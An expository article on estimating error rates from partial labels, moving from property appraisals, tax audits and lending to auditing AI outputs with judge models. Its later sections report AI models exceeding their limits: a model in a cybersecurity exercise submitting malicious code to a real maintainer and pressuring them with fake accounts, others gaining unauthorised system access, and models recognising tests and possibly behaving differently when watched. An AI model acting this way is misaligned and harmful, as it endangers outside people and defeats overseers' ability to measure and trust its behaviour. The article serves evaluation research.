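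How much the estimates f help depends on ρ², their squared correlation with Y, which is 0.46 here. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests as a rule of thumb for judge models that ρ² should be at least 0.4 for the method to be worthwhile. Arawjo's software also requires at least 15 human labels to produce results.

The method works no matter how inaccurate the predictions are, but only if the correction from the labelled sample applies to the other cases. Suppose the auditor uses the 200 sales instead of the appraisals. If the independent model estimates an overvaluation rate of 17% among sold homes, and the true rate is 19%, the correction is 2 points and the estimate for unsold homes is 26%. The auditor could not tell from the calculation that the model misses more overvaluations among unsold homes. The interval might even be narrower than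 with the appraisals, because there are 200 labels instead of 100.

The basic version of the method assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, which random sampling ensures. It also assumes that the system making the predictions was trained on other data. If the auditor trained the independent model on the 100 appraisals, the model would fit them unusually well and the correction would be too small.

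Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator. It is also the doubly robust estimator, with every unsold home's selection probability set to 100/800. Because the auditor chose that probability, a random audit avoids the failure that Kang and Schafer found when both models were wrong.

### Random audits of tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service usually audits returns that look suspicious, so the errors it finds are a poor guide to errors in other returns. Its National Research Program audits a random sample instead. According to Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure*, the programme selected about 46,000 returns between 2001 and 2004 and oversampled high-income ones to let researchers draw conclusions about them. It was the first such study since 1988.

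The audits contribute to an estimate of the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay on time. The US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024) gives it as $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, or 15% of all tax owed. The IRS has since delayed releasing its latest figure, as Bell (2026) reported in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*.

Random selection removes the bias from choosing which cases to check, but mistakes in checking them can still bias the estimate. IRS examiners miss some errors even in research audits. GAO explains that the IRS adjusts the results statistically for those missed errors, and the adjustment is large. Likewise, if the city's appraisers correctly classify 90% of overvalued homes and 90% of the others, a measured overvaluation rate of 30% means a true rate of 25%, because (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.25.

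The IRS has also piloted an AI method for selecting taxpayers to audit, and GAO found that the agency had not documented key components and technical specifications. AI selection can still allow a sound estimate if every return has a known, non-zero chance of selection, but nobody can calculate the weights without a record of those chances.

### Lending to rejected applicants at random

An appraiser can value a home that hasn't sold, but a lender can get a repayment label for a rejected applicant only by making the loan.

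Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including many that it would normally have rejected. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers Monedo had accepted in the usual way.

The researchers used the random loans to test methods that estimate a credit score's performance without those loans. The table gives each method's typical error. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities.

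| Method | Error in estimated AUROC | Error in estimated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.123 | 0.031 |
| Reweighting | 0.128 | 0.035 |
| Doubly robust | Not available | 0.051 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 0.007 |

Reweighting did no better on these measures than ignoring the rejected applicants, and the doubly robust method, which the researchers had to adapt for credit scoring, did worse. Their own Bayesian method came much closer. It repeatedly draws random outcomes for the rejected applicants, based on prior estimates of each applicant's risk, and averages the results. Without the random loans, however, the lender could not have known which method to trust.

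The 66% figure is too high to fit the rest of the data, however. Excluding the random loans, Monedo accepted 69% of the applications in the dataset. Even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the overall default rate would be 0.69 × 39% + 31%, or about 58%. The random loans must therefore come from a riskier mix of applicants than the other records, possibly because the dataset leaves out many rejections. The researchers report historical acceptance rates of between 20% and 40% at Monedo. The mismatch between the random loans and the other records may cause some of reweighting's error.

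A lender can limit the risk by randomizing approval only for borderline applicants. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes an experiment at a South African lender with over 3,000 new applicants. Loan officers approved about 1,700 as usual and judged 705 too risky to consider. For each of the remaining 787, a computer generated a message to approve the loan with probability 0.50 or 0.25, depending on the applicant's credit score.

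The officers' pay gave them reasons to avoid risk, and only 53% of the applicants with an "approve" message got a loan. The repayment records therefore cover the borderline applicants whom staff were willing to accept, not a random sample of all of them. Karlan and Zinman could measure the effect of access to credit by comparing everyone with an "approve" message to everyone without one. An auditor who wants the default rate can't do this, because applicants who never borrowed have no repayment record. The experiment also provides no evidence about the 705 applicants whom the officers ruled out.

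### The price of learning from risky decisions

Monedo's random sample produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of loans to its usual customers would have. But the company learned from it how far off its other estimates were, which affects every later decision about whom to accept.

*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) finds that, when applicants' features are ignored, a lender's best policy is an acceptance threshold that gets stricter as labels accumulate. Early on, the lender should accept applicants who look slightly unprofitable, because it can discover that it misjudged an applicant only by accepting them. An earlier paper, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), shows that a decision-maker who values the distant future as much as the present should keep accepting some cases indefinitely.

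Those policies aim to maximise long-run benefit, so their samples may not suit an audit. An audit also requires the lender to record each applicant's chance of approval. The lender could approve 20% of applicants just below its cut-off and 2% of those far below, then weight their outcomes by 5 and 50. This costs less than approving both groups equally often, but the estimate then depends heavily on a few very risky loans. Smaller loans would also cut the cost, though someone who repays $100 might not repay $1,000.

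The borrower takes a risk too. The South African lender's standard loan had an annual interest rate of 200%. Six to twelve months later, applicants whom the computer had selected for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry, but they reported more depression and stress. Karlan and Zinman also found some evidence that the loans were profitable, so exploration may have benefited both sides on balance in this case. The lender did not tell applicants that chance played a part in the decision, so they had no opportunity to refuse.

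Other decisions are harder to randomise. A court that released defendants at random to learn their risk would put other people at risk without their consent, and a biopsy can harm a patient who probably doesn't need one. An auditor can ask patients for consent, or look for safer evidence, such as later diagnoses or the records of unusually lenient judges. If the risk is still too great for some cases, the auditor should leave them out of the random sample and report the error rate only for the rest.

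## Auditing language-model outputs when only some can be checked

Developers can run a language model on as many test tasks as they like, and a wrong answer in a test usually harms nobody. Finding out which answers are right is harder. A computer can check a sum instantly, but an expert may need an afternoon to judge a business plan. The labeled answers are therefore mostly those that are easy to check or that somebody had a reason to check.

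### Where the labels come from

| Source of labels | Which outputs get one | Likely effect on measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answers and proof checkers | Tasks with one right answer, and formal proofs | Too high for open-ended work |
| Tests for code | Tasks for which someone wrote tests | Too high, unless the tests reject correct code |
| User ratings and complaints | Answers that pleased, surprised or annoyed someone | Too low for complaints, unclear for ratings |
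| Flags for review | Outputs that a filter or grader found suspicious | Too low |
| Expert grading | Work that experts can judge quickly | Unclear, often too high |

Many developers reward a model during training when its answer passes an automatic check. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that this could make models better at tasks a program can score than at other tasks. Proof checkers give the most trustworthy labels, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalized Riemann hypothesis as examples of recent progress. But a proof checker can assess only proofs written in a formal language, which excludes most of what people ask a model to do.

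Tests for code cover only some tasks and only some qualities of the code. METR chose programming issues that came with good tests, and it warns that such issues may be more clearly defined than most. OpenAI notes that tests can also reject correct solutions, because programmers often write them to confirm one particular change.

Kelly and colleagues began by collecting widely shared posts on X and Reddit about models getting easy questions wrong. These posts show what kinds of mistakes models make but not how often they make them, because people rarely post about a model getting an easy question right.

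Flagging a question can prevent a model from producing the answer an auditor wants to grade. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, safeguards send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. Fable never answers the rerouted questions, so its recorded answers are poor evidence of how it would handle them.

Reviewing only suspicious outputs also hides one kind of grading error. Kelly and colleagues used one model to grade answers and a second to examine those marked wrong. The second model considered about 3% of these correct or defensible. This audit left out the answers marked right, so it can't show how many wrong answers the grader accepted. Medical researchers face the same problem when they biopsy only patients with abnormal scans.

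Experts can grade only some open-ended work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from real freelance projects. It excludes work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation, and work that is hard to examine in a web browser, such as back-end software. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares models with experts on executives' decisions, notes that each new model needs fresh grading, and by then the original experts may be unavailable.

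### Code that passes its tests

METR's 2025 comparison used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, whose programmers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve each one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff then read 15 of its patches (proposed changes to the code) and judged that none was ready to merge.

Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. Four is a very small sample, though. If half of all test-passing patches were ready to merge, a sample of four would contain none that were ready about 6% of the time.

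In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 patches by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. After METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing, the share of patches the maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. They would not have merged about half of the patches that passed. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, without feedback, so METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what models can do.

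The adjustment matters because maintainers are noisy graders. They would have merged only 68% of 47 human patches that their projects had in fact accepted. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% becomes 50%. This assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never approve a bad patch. If they approved 10% of bad patches, the same 34% would imply a true rate of:

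(0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) = 41%

The 68% is itself uncertain by about 13 points either way, which alone could put the adjusted figure anywhere from 42% to 62%.

METR also assumes that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where the tests had rejected valid code. With a sample that small, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 19%. Since about 44% of all patches failed the tests, a 19% rate would roughly halve the 24-point gap.

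Newer benchmarks are designed to include the maintainers' standards in the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and the rules for passing them. The grading combines tests, limits on which files a patch may change, and a judge model that reviews the code against written criteria.

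In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. It used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output was correct, so the patch would have passed a test of the output. It failed under the maintainer's rules because a later change to the function would not affect the lines printed directly.

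Each task author also tests the grading, first by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution and then by trying to write a valid solution that the rules reject. Any auditor who relies on an automatic grader could do the same. The results still depend on what the maintainers consider essential, and some programmers would have merged the patch with the long warning.

Current models probably do better on this kind of test than the ones METR studied would. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. That benchmark uses different tasks and grading from METR's study, so the scores don't show how much the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments has narrowed.

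### Repeated answers and whole projects

A benchmark that counts only one answer to each question can misrepresent reliability even if it grades every answer correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 easy questions in 136 families of four similar ones. In one family, the model counts objects in a picture. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

For the five best models, 96% to 98% of individual answers were correct. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. That chance averaged 86% across the same five models.

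Some drop is inevitable, because one mistake in 16 answers is enough to fail. The size of the drop depends on whether a model keeps failing the same questions.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers correct | 97.8% | 91.2% |
| All 16 correct, if mistakes were independent | 70% | 23% |
| All 16 correct, as measured | 92.4% | 63.0% |

Both models did much better than they would have if their mistakes had been independent, because the mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. The single-answer figure suits a person who asks one question, but the lower figure is more relevant to a program that makes many such requests and needs every one to succeed.

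Neither figure describes everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from an earlier panel had failed it at least once, so even the single-answer scores probably understate how well models do on easy questions in general. They acknowledge this and note that 16 of the 18 models came out after they finished collecting questions.

The *Remote Labor Index* instead tests whole projects, such as an architectural design or a short animation. Human evaluators compare the model's work with the original professional's and pass it if a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but found that work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

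Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but chance alone can produce high agreement when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. If they each passed a random 41%, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so at that pass rate 94% agreement would be good evidence of consistent grading.

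### How well judge models agree with people

A judge model can estimate with little effort whether each AI output is correct, much as an independent valuation model estimates the price of each unsold home. The auditor has to find out how accurate the judge model's estimates are.

*Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. It also cites another team's finding that when GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10, its scores distinguished only three levels of quality as measured by human scores. An auditor should therefore give little weight to the difference between a 7 and an 8.

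Agreement also depends on which people the judge is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two groups of people. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined scores were reliable, so random noise doesn't explain the difference. The crowdworkers seem to have been judging something different from what the experts judged. An audit report should therefore identify the people who provided its labels and give the rate of agreement.

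Judges also tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias, so the judges were probably responding to something in the answers themselves. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for answer quality and still found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same family, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers.

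Language models can favor their own outputs when grading, even with detailed criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this self-preference on health and programming tasks, and it was stronger for longer answers.

But some apparent self-preference is only poor judgement. A model that got a question wrong is often bad at judging other answers to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer by mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a comparison that separates the two. If a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a right one 40% of the time, and a similar model's wrong answer over a right one 35% of the time, only the 5-point difference is self-preference.

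### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using several judges would help more if they made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

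If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the information in their combined votes is roughly equal to that of this many independent judges:

Effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, both applied this formula.

| Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
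|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |

With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would produce an average vote only as precise as that of about 2.6 (1/0.39) independent judges. The formula does not measure how often the majority is right.

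The GPT, Claude and Grok judges chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges were each wrong on 8% of questions and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.6%. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 5%, so when one judge was wrong, the other would be wrong too about 60% of the time.

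Kohli found that when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The best single judge did about as well as the majority vote or better. The tasks ask how two sentences relate, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the majority view of 100 people, so some of the judges' errors may be on questions with no clear answer.

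Other studies have found similar patterns. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

Ignoring shared errors can make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare two systems on 100 questions, an auditor might treat the results as 1,000 separate observations. Hossain and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, this produced a statistically significant result in 28% of samples where a test that counted each question once did not.

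Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate, at 93.3%, despite being less independent.

### Correcting a judge with expert labels

Agreement between judges can't reveal the errors they share, so an auditor needs some expert labels. Suppose a model has answered 10,000 questions and a judge passes 82% of the answers. The auditor draws 400 at random and has experts grade them.

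| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 288 | 36 | 324 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 68 | 76 |
| Total | 296 | 104 | 400 |

The judge passes 81% of the sample and the experts pass 74%, so the judge's pass rate is 7 points too high. Subtracting those 7 points from the judge's 82% pass rate on all 10,000 answers gives a prediction-powered estimate of 75%.

The judge and the experts agree on 356 of the 400 answers, or 89%, but the judge catches only 68 of the 104 answers that the experts fail, or 65%. An auditor who mainly wants to find bad answers should report both figures.

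The variance formula from the random audit of homes gives a margin of error of 3.2 points, compared with 4.3 points for the 400 expert grades alone. Without the judge, experts would have to grade about 730 answers to get the same 3.2-point margin, so using the judge saves about 45% of their work. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such correction can save more than half of the expert grades if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

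An auditor can also correct the total using the judge's two error rates, an approach that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops further. The judge passes 97.3% of the answers that experts pass and 34.6% of those they fail, which gives:

(0.82 − 0.346) / (0.973 − 0.346) = 76%

As with the homes, the correction needs a random sample. If the experts had instead graded the 400 answers that were quickest to check, the judge might have passed 90% and the experts 88%, and the prediction-powered estimate would have been 80%.

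The correction also applies only to the model whose answers the experts graded. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades, because a judge can score one model's answers too high and another's too low.

### Error that changes with difficulty

Kim and colleagues found an equivalent of regressive error in judges that grade each answer by comparing it with their own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Such a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer is wrong, and it accepts a wrong answer that matches its own.

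Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions. A weaker model is right only on questions that the judge also gets right, while a stronger model is right on all of those and some others. When the judge and a model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 95% |
| Right, and the judge agrees | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong, and the judge agrees | 12% | 3% |
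| Accuracy according to the judge | 72% | 83% |

The true gap of 35 points shrinks to 11. Real models' right answers overlap less neatly than this, so the distortion is usually smaller.

An auditor may also want to know whether a model or judge makes more errors on harder tasks. This requires a measure of difficulty in place of the sale price, and the most useful one is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, for example, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 38% success rate on issues averaging 1.3 hours is similar to its earlier result of about 50% on tasks that took people an hour. The projects in the *Remote Labor Index* took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. The auditor can group tasks by human time, draw a random sample from each group and compare the error rates.

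Human time is noisy, because one programmer may take twice as long as another. This noise does less harm than noise in sale prices, which creates a false slope because the price appears both in the assessment ratio and on the scale. Human time isn't used to judge whether the model's answer is right, so noise in it usually only makes a real slope look flatter.

A more serious limitation is that the questions people tend to get wrong differ from those models tend to get wrong. Across 19 types of question, Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy. People did worst on logical deduction, which models nearly always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the types on which models did worst. If long tasks involve more logic and short ones more pictures, a model could appear to become more accurate as tasks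 get harder. The auditor should therefore compare long and short tasks of the same type.

Ranking tasks by how often the model succeeds recreates the noise artefact from property ratios, because the same luck affects both the ranking and the result. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on every task and attempts each one four times. By chance, it will succeed at most twice on about 18% of the tasks. An auditor who called those tasks hard would find a success rate of 46% on them, but on new attempts the model would succeed 80% of the time. If the auditor has to use success to measure difficulty, one set of attempts should be used to rank the tasks and another to measure the error.

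The same precaution applies to a judge's scores. If an auditor sorts answers by noisy expert scores, a fair judge will seem to overrate the worst answers and underrate the best. The auditor can instead sort the answers by a second expert's scores and compare the judge's scores with the first expert's.

Auditing by language or user group doesn't require a scale, but it does require enough labels. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 answers above are in English and 1,000 are in Swahili.

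| | English | Swahili | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge's pass rate | 83% | 73% | 82% |
| Answers graded by experts | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Judge too generous by | 5 points | 25 points | 7 points |
| Corrected pass rate | 78% | 48% | 75% |

Applying the overall correction to Swahili would give 66%, which is 18 points too high. The corrected Swahili figure has a margin of error of about 13 points because it relies on only 40 expert grades. An auditor who cares about accuracy in Swahili should oversample those answers, as with the riverside flats. The same method works for groups of users, such as people writing in a second language, if the records identify them.

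### Which earlier tools carry over

| Tool | Use for AI outputs | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Level and spread of ratios | Sometimes | The output is a positive amount, such as a cost estimate |
| Tests for regressive error | Yes, in adapted form | The measure of difficulty doesn't depend on the graded answers |
| Checks for equal treatment | Yes | The auditor can find tasks that the model did not see in training |
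| Weighting | Yes | Recorded features explain which outputs get labels, and every kind of output has some |
| Heckman model | Rarely | Something affects whether an output gets checked but not its quality |
| Contraction | Sometimes | Reviewers differ in strictness and receive outputs at random |
| Bounds | Yes | None for the widest range, and a defensible limit for a narrower one |
| Group comparisons | Yes | Each group has enough labels, and graders are equally accurate for all groups |
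| Random audit | Yes | Experts can grade whatever the sample contains |
| Corrected judge model | Yes | The expert labels come from a random sample of the same model's outputs |

Weighting the checked answers can help when a company checks billing questions more often than technical ones, but it can't make accuracy on exam questions represent accuracy on business plans.

The length of the review queue might serve as the variable the Heckman model needs, one that affects whether an answer is labelled but not its quality. This would hold if reviewers check fewer answers on busy days and the answers on those days are otherwise the same. But a surge in demand could also bring harder questions, and then the method would fail.

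Contraction suits outcomes that appear only after a reviewer approves a case. For example, a software company learns whether a patch causes a fault only if someone merges it. If the company assigns patches to reviewers at random, an auditor can use the patches merged by the most lenient reviewer to compare a model's choices with those of a stricter reviewer.

If none of these conditions holds, the auditor can still calculate bounds. Suppose a program can check 60% of a model's outputs and finds 90% of them correct. The overall accuracy is between 54% and 94%, depending on how many of the other outputs are correct. If experts grade a random 100 of those and find 50 correct, the estimate becomes 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

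## Where these methods fail for more capable models

A random audit of AI outputs relies on the model behaving the same way whether or not anyone will grade its work, and on experts being able to grade every output in the sample. A capable model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, and some models produce work that no expert can check at a reasonable cost.

### How often models recognise a test

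Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognize tests by showing them transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) updates the method by collecting fresh test transcripts from each model. It contains 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Agentic transcripts, in which the model carries out a task with tools, make up 24% of the test transcripts and 44% of the real ones. A model that classified every chat as a test and every agentic transcript as real would have an AUROC of 0.60 without using any other difference between them, so chats and agentic transcripts need separate scores.

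*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model about a transcript doesn't show whether it recognised the test while doing the task. Researchers therefore also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. For 11 of the 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), such remarks appeared in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition.

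A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the best classifier separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that this information affects what they do.

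Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites experiments in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which such remarks had little effect. The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the test.

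### The UK replay study

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access, in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as part of the simulation.

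In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that run with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it still attacked in every run, even with 16 edits. With an added section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. An auditor who relied on the model's answers would have misjudged its behaviour.

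The researchers then tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party and, when it did not, the main explanation in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
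| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might attack more often if attacking were easier.

Newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, meaning that someone was checking whether they would follow their instructions and avoid harm. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or test awareness.

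A simple bound shows how much depends on recognition. Let t be the rate of misconduct in the test and r the share of runs in which the model recognises an alignment test. The rate in the other runs, b, must satisfy:

(t − r) / (1 − r) ≤ b ≤ t / (1 − r)

The limits can't go below 0% or above 100%.

| | Misconduct in test | Runs recognised | Possible misconduct when unrecognised |
|---|---|---|---|
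| Mythos 5, from its reasoning | 60% | 2% | 59% to 61% |
| Mythos 5, when asked afterwards | 60% | 45% | 27% to 100% |
| Hypothetical newer model | 1% | 50% | 0% to 2% |
| Hypothetical newer model | 1% | 95% | 0% to 20% |
| Hypothetical newer model | 1% | 99% | 0% to 100% |

If the newer model recognises half of the tests, it is much safer than Mythos 5 in the other half, but if it recognises 99% of them, the results are consistent with no improvement.

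If recognising an alignment test only ever makes a model more careful, Mythos 5's misconduct rate when it doesn't recognise one is at least 60%. But a model may also attack because it believes its surroundings are simulated and nobody will be harmed, in which case the test would overstate misconduct in real use. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% misconduct rate is hard to interpret.

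### Why weighting can't repair this

Weighting assumes that cases with the same recorded features have the same error rate in tests and in real use. This assumption fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The problem resembles sales chasing, except that the model can treat sampled cases differently without being told which ones they are.

Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts three times as often in real use as in tests.

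| | Coding | Writing | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Share of real use | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Shortcuts in tests | 2% | 1% | 1.3% |
| Shortcuts in real use | 6% | 3% | 4.8% |

Weighting the tests to match real use raises the estimate from 1.3% to 1.6%. This corrects the mix of tasks perfectly, but the estimate is still only a third of the true rate, and running more tests or recording more features would not improve it.

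More realistic tests might keep models from recognising that they are being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built scenarios that the models under test could not reliably tell from real deployment data. But small clues can reveal a test. In another experiment, UK AISI put an AI agent in a closed test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was.

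Researchers with access to a model's internals can also try to suppress its recognition of tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment on a model trained to behave differently in tests. Adjusting the model's internal activity made it behave in a test as it did with real users. This is encouraging, but an auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know in advance which behaviour the adjustment should bring back.

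### What samples from real use can add

An auditor can avoid the problem by drawing outputs at random from the records of real use. The model can't have behaved differently on the chosen cases, because they were chosen after it had finished the work. If it suspects a test in some real conversations, the sample will reflect how that affects its behavior in use.

Such suspicions can be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

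Random sampling often misses rare failures. To look for more incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no other cases as severe. The remaining 472 million transcripts went through only the first scan. If an auditor drew 100,000 of those at random and found nothing, the true rate could still be 3 in 100,000, or about 14,000 transcripts. The real number is probably far lower, since most of those models presumably had no internet access, but the auditor couldn't conclude that from the sample alone.

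Records of past use also contain no evidence about situations that haven't arisen. If no customer has yet let a model manage a payroll, the auditor can learn how it would behave only by testing it or by taking the risk of letting it manage a real one. Someone must still be able to recognise a mistake in each sampled output.

### When nobody can supply the label

Suppose a model reviews a large company's software and outputs a list of security flaws, along with a claim that the list is complete. An expert can confirm each flaw on the list, but checking whether the list is complete could take a team a year. If an auditor needs 100 such labels, the work could take 100 team-years. In practice these outputs have no chance of being labeled, so the overlap assumption fails.

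Random selection doesn't solve this. If experts can grade only 70 of 100 sampled outputs, the error rate on the other 30 remains unknown, and replacing them with outputs that are easier to grade would only hide the gap.

A judge model can grade every case, but auditors still need to know how accurate its grades are on work that experts can't check. Adding more judges may not solve this, because they may share the same mistakes. Researchers study the problem using tasks with known answers, which they hide from a weaker grader.

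### Experiments with hidden answers

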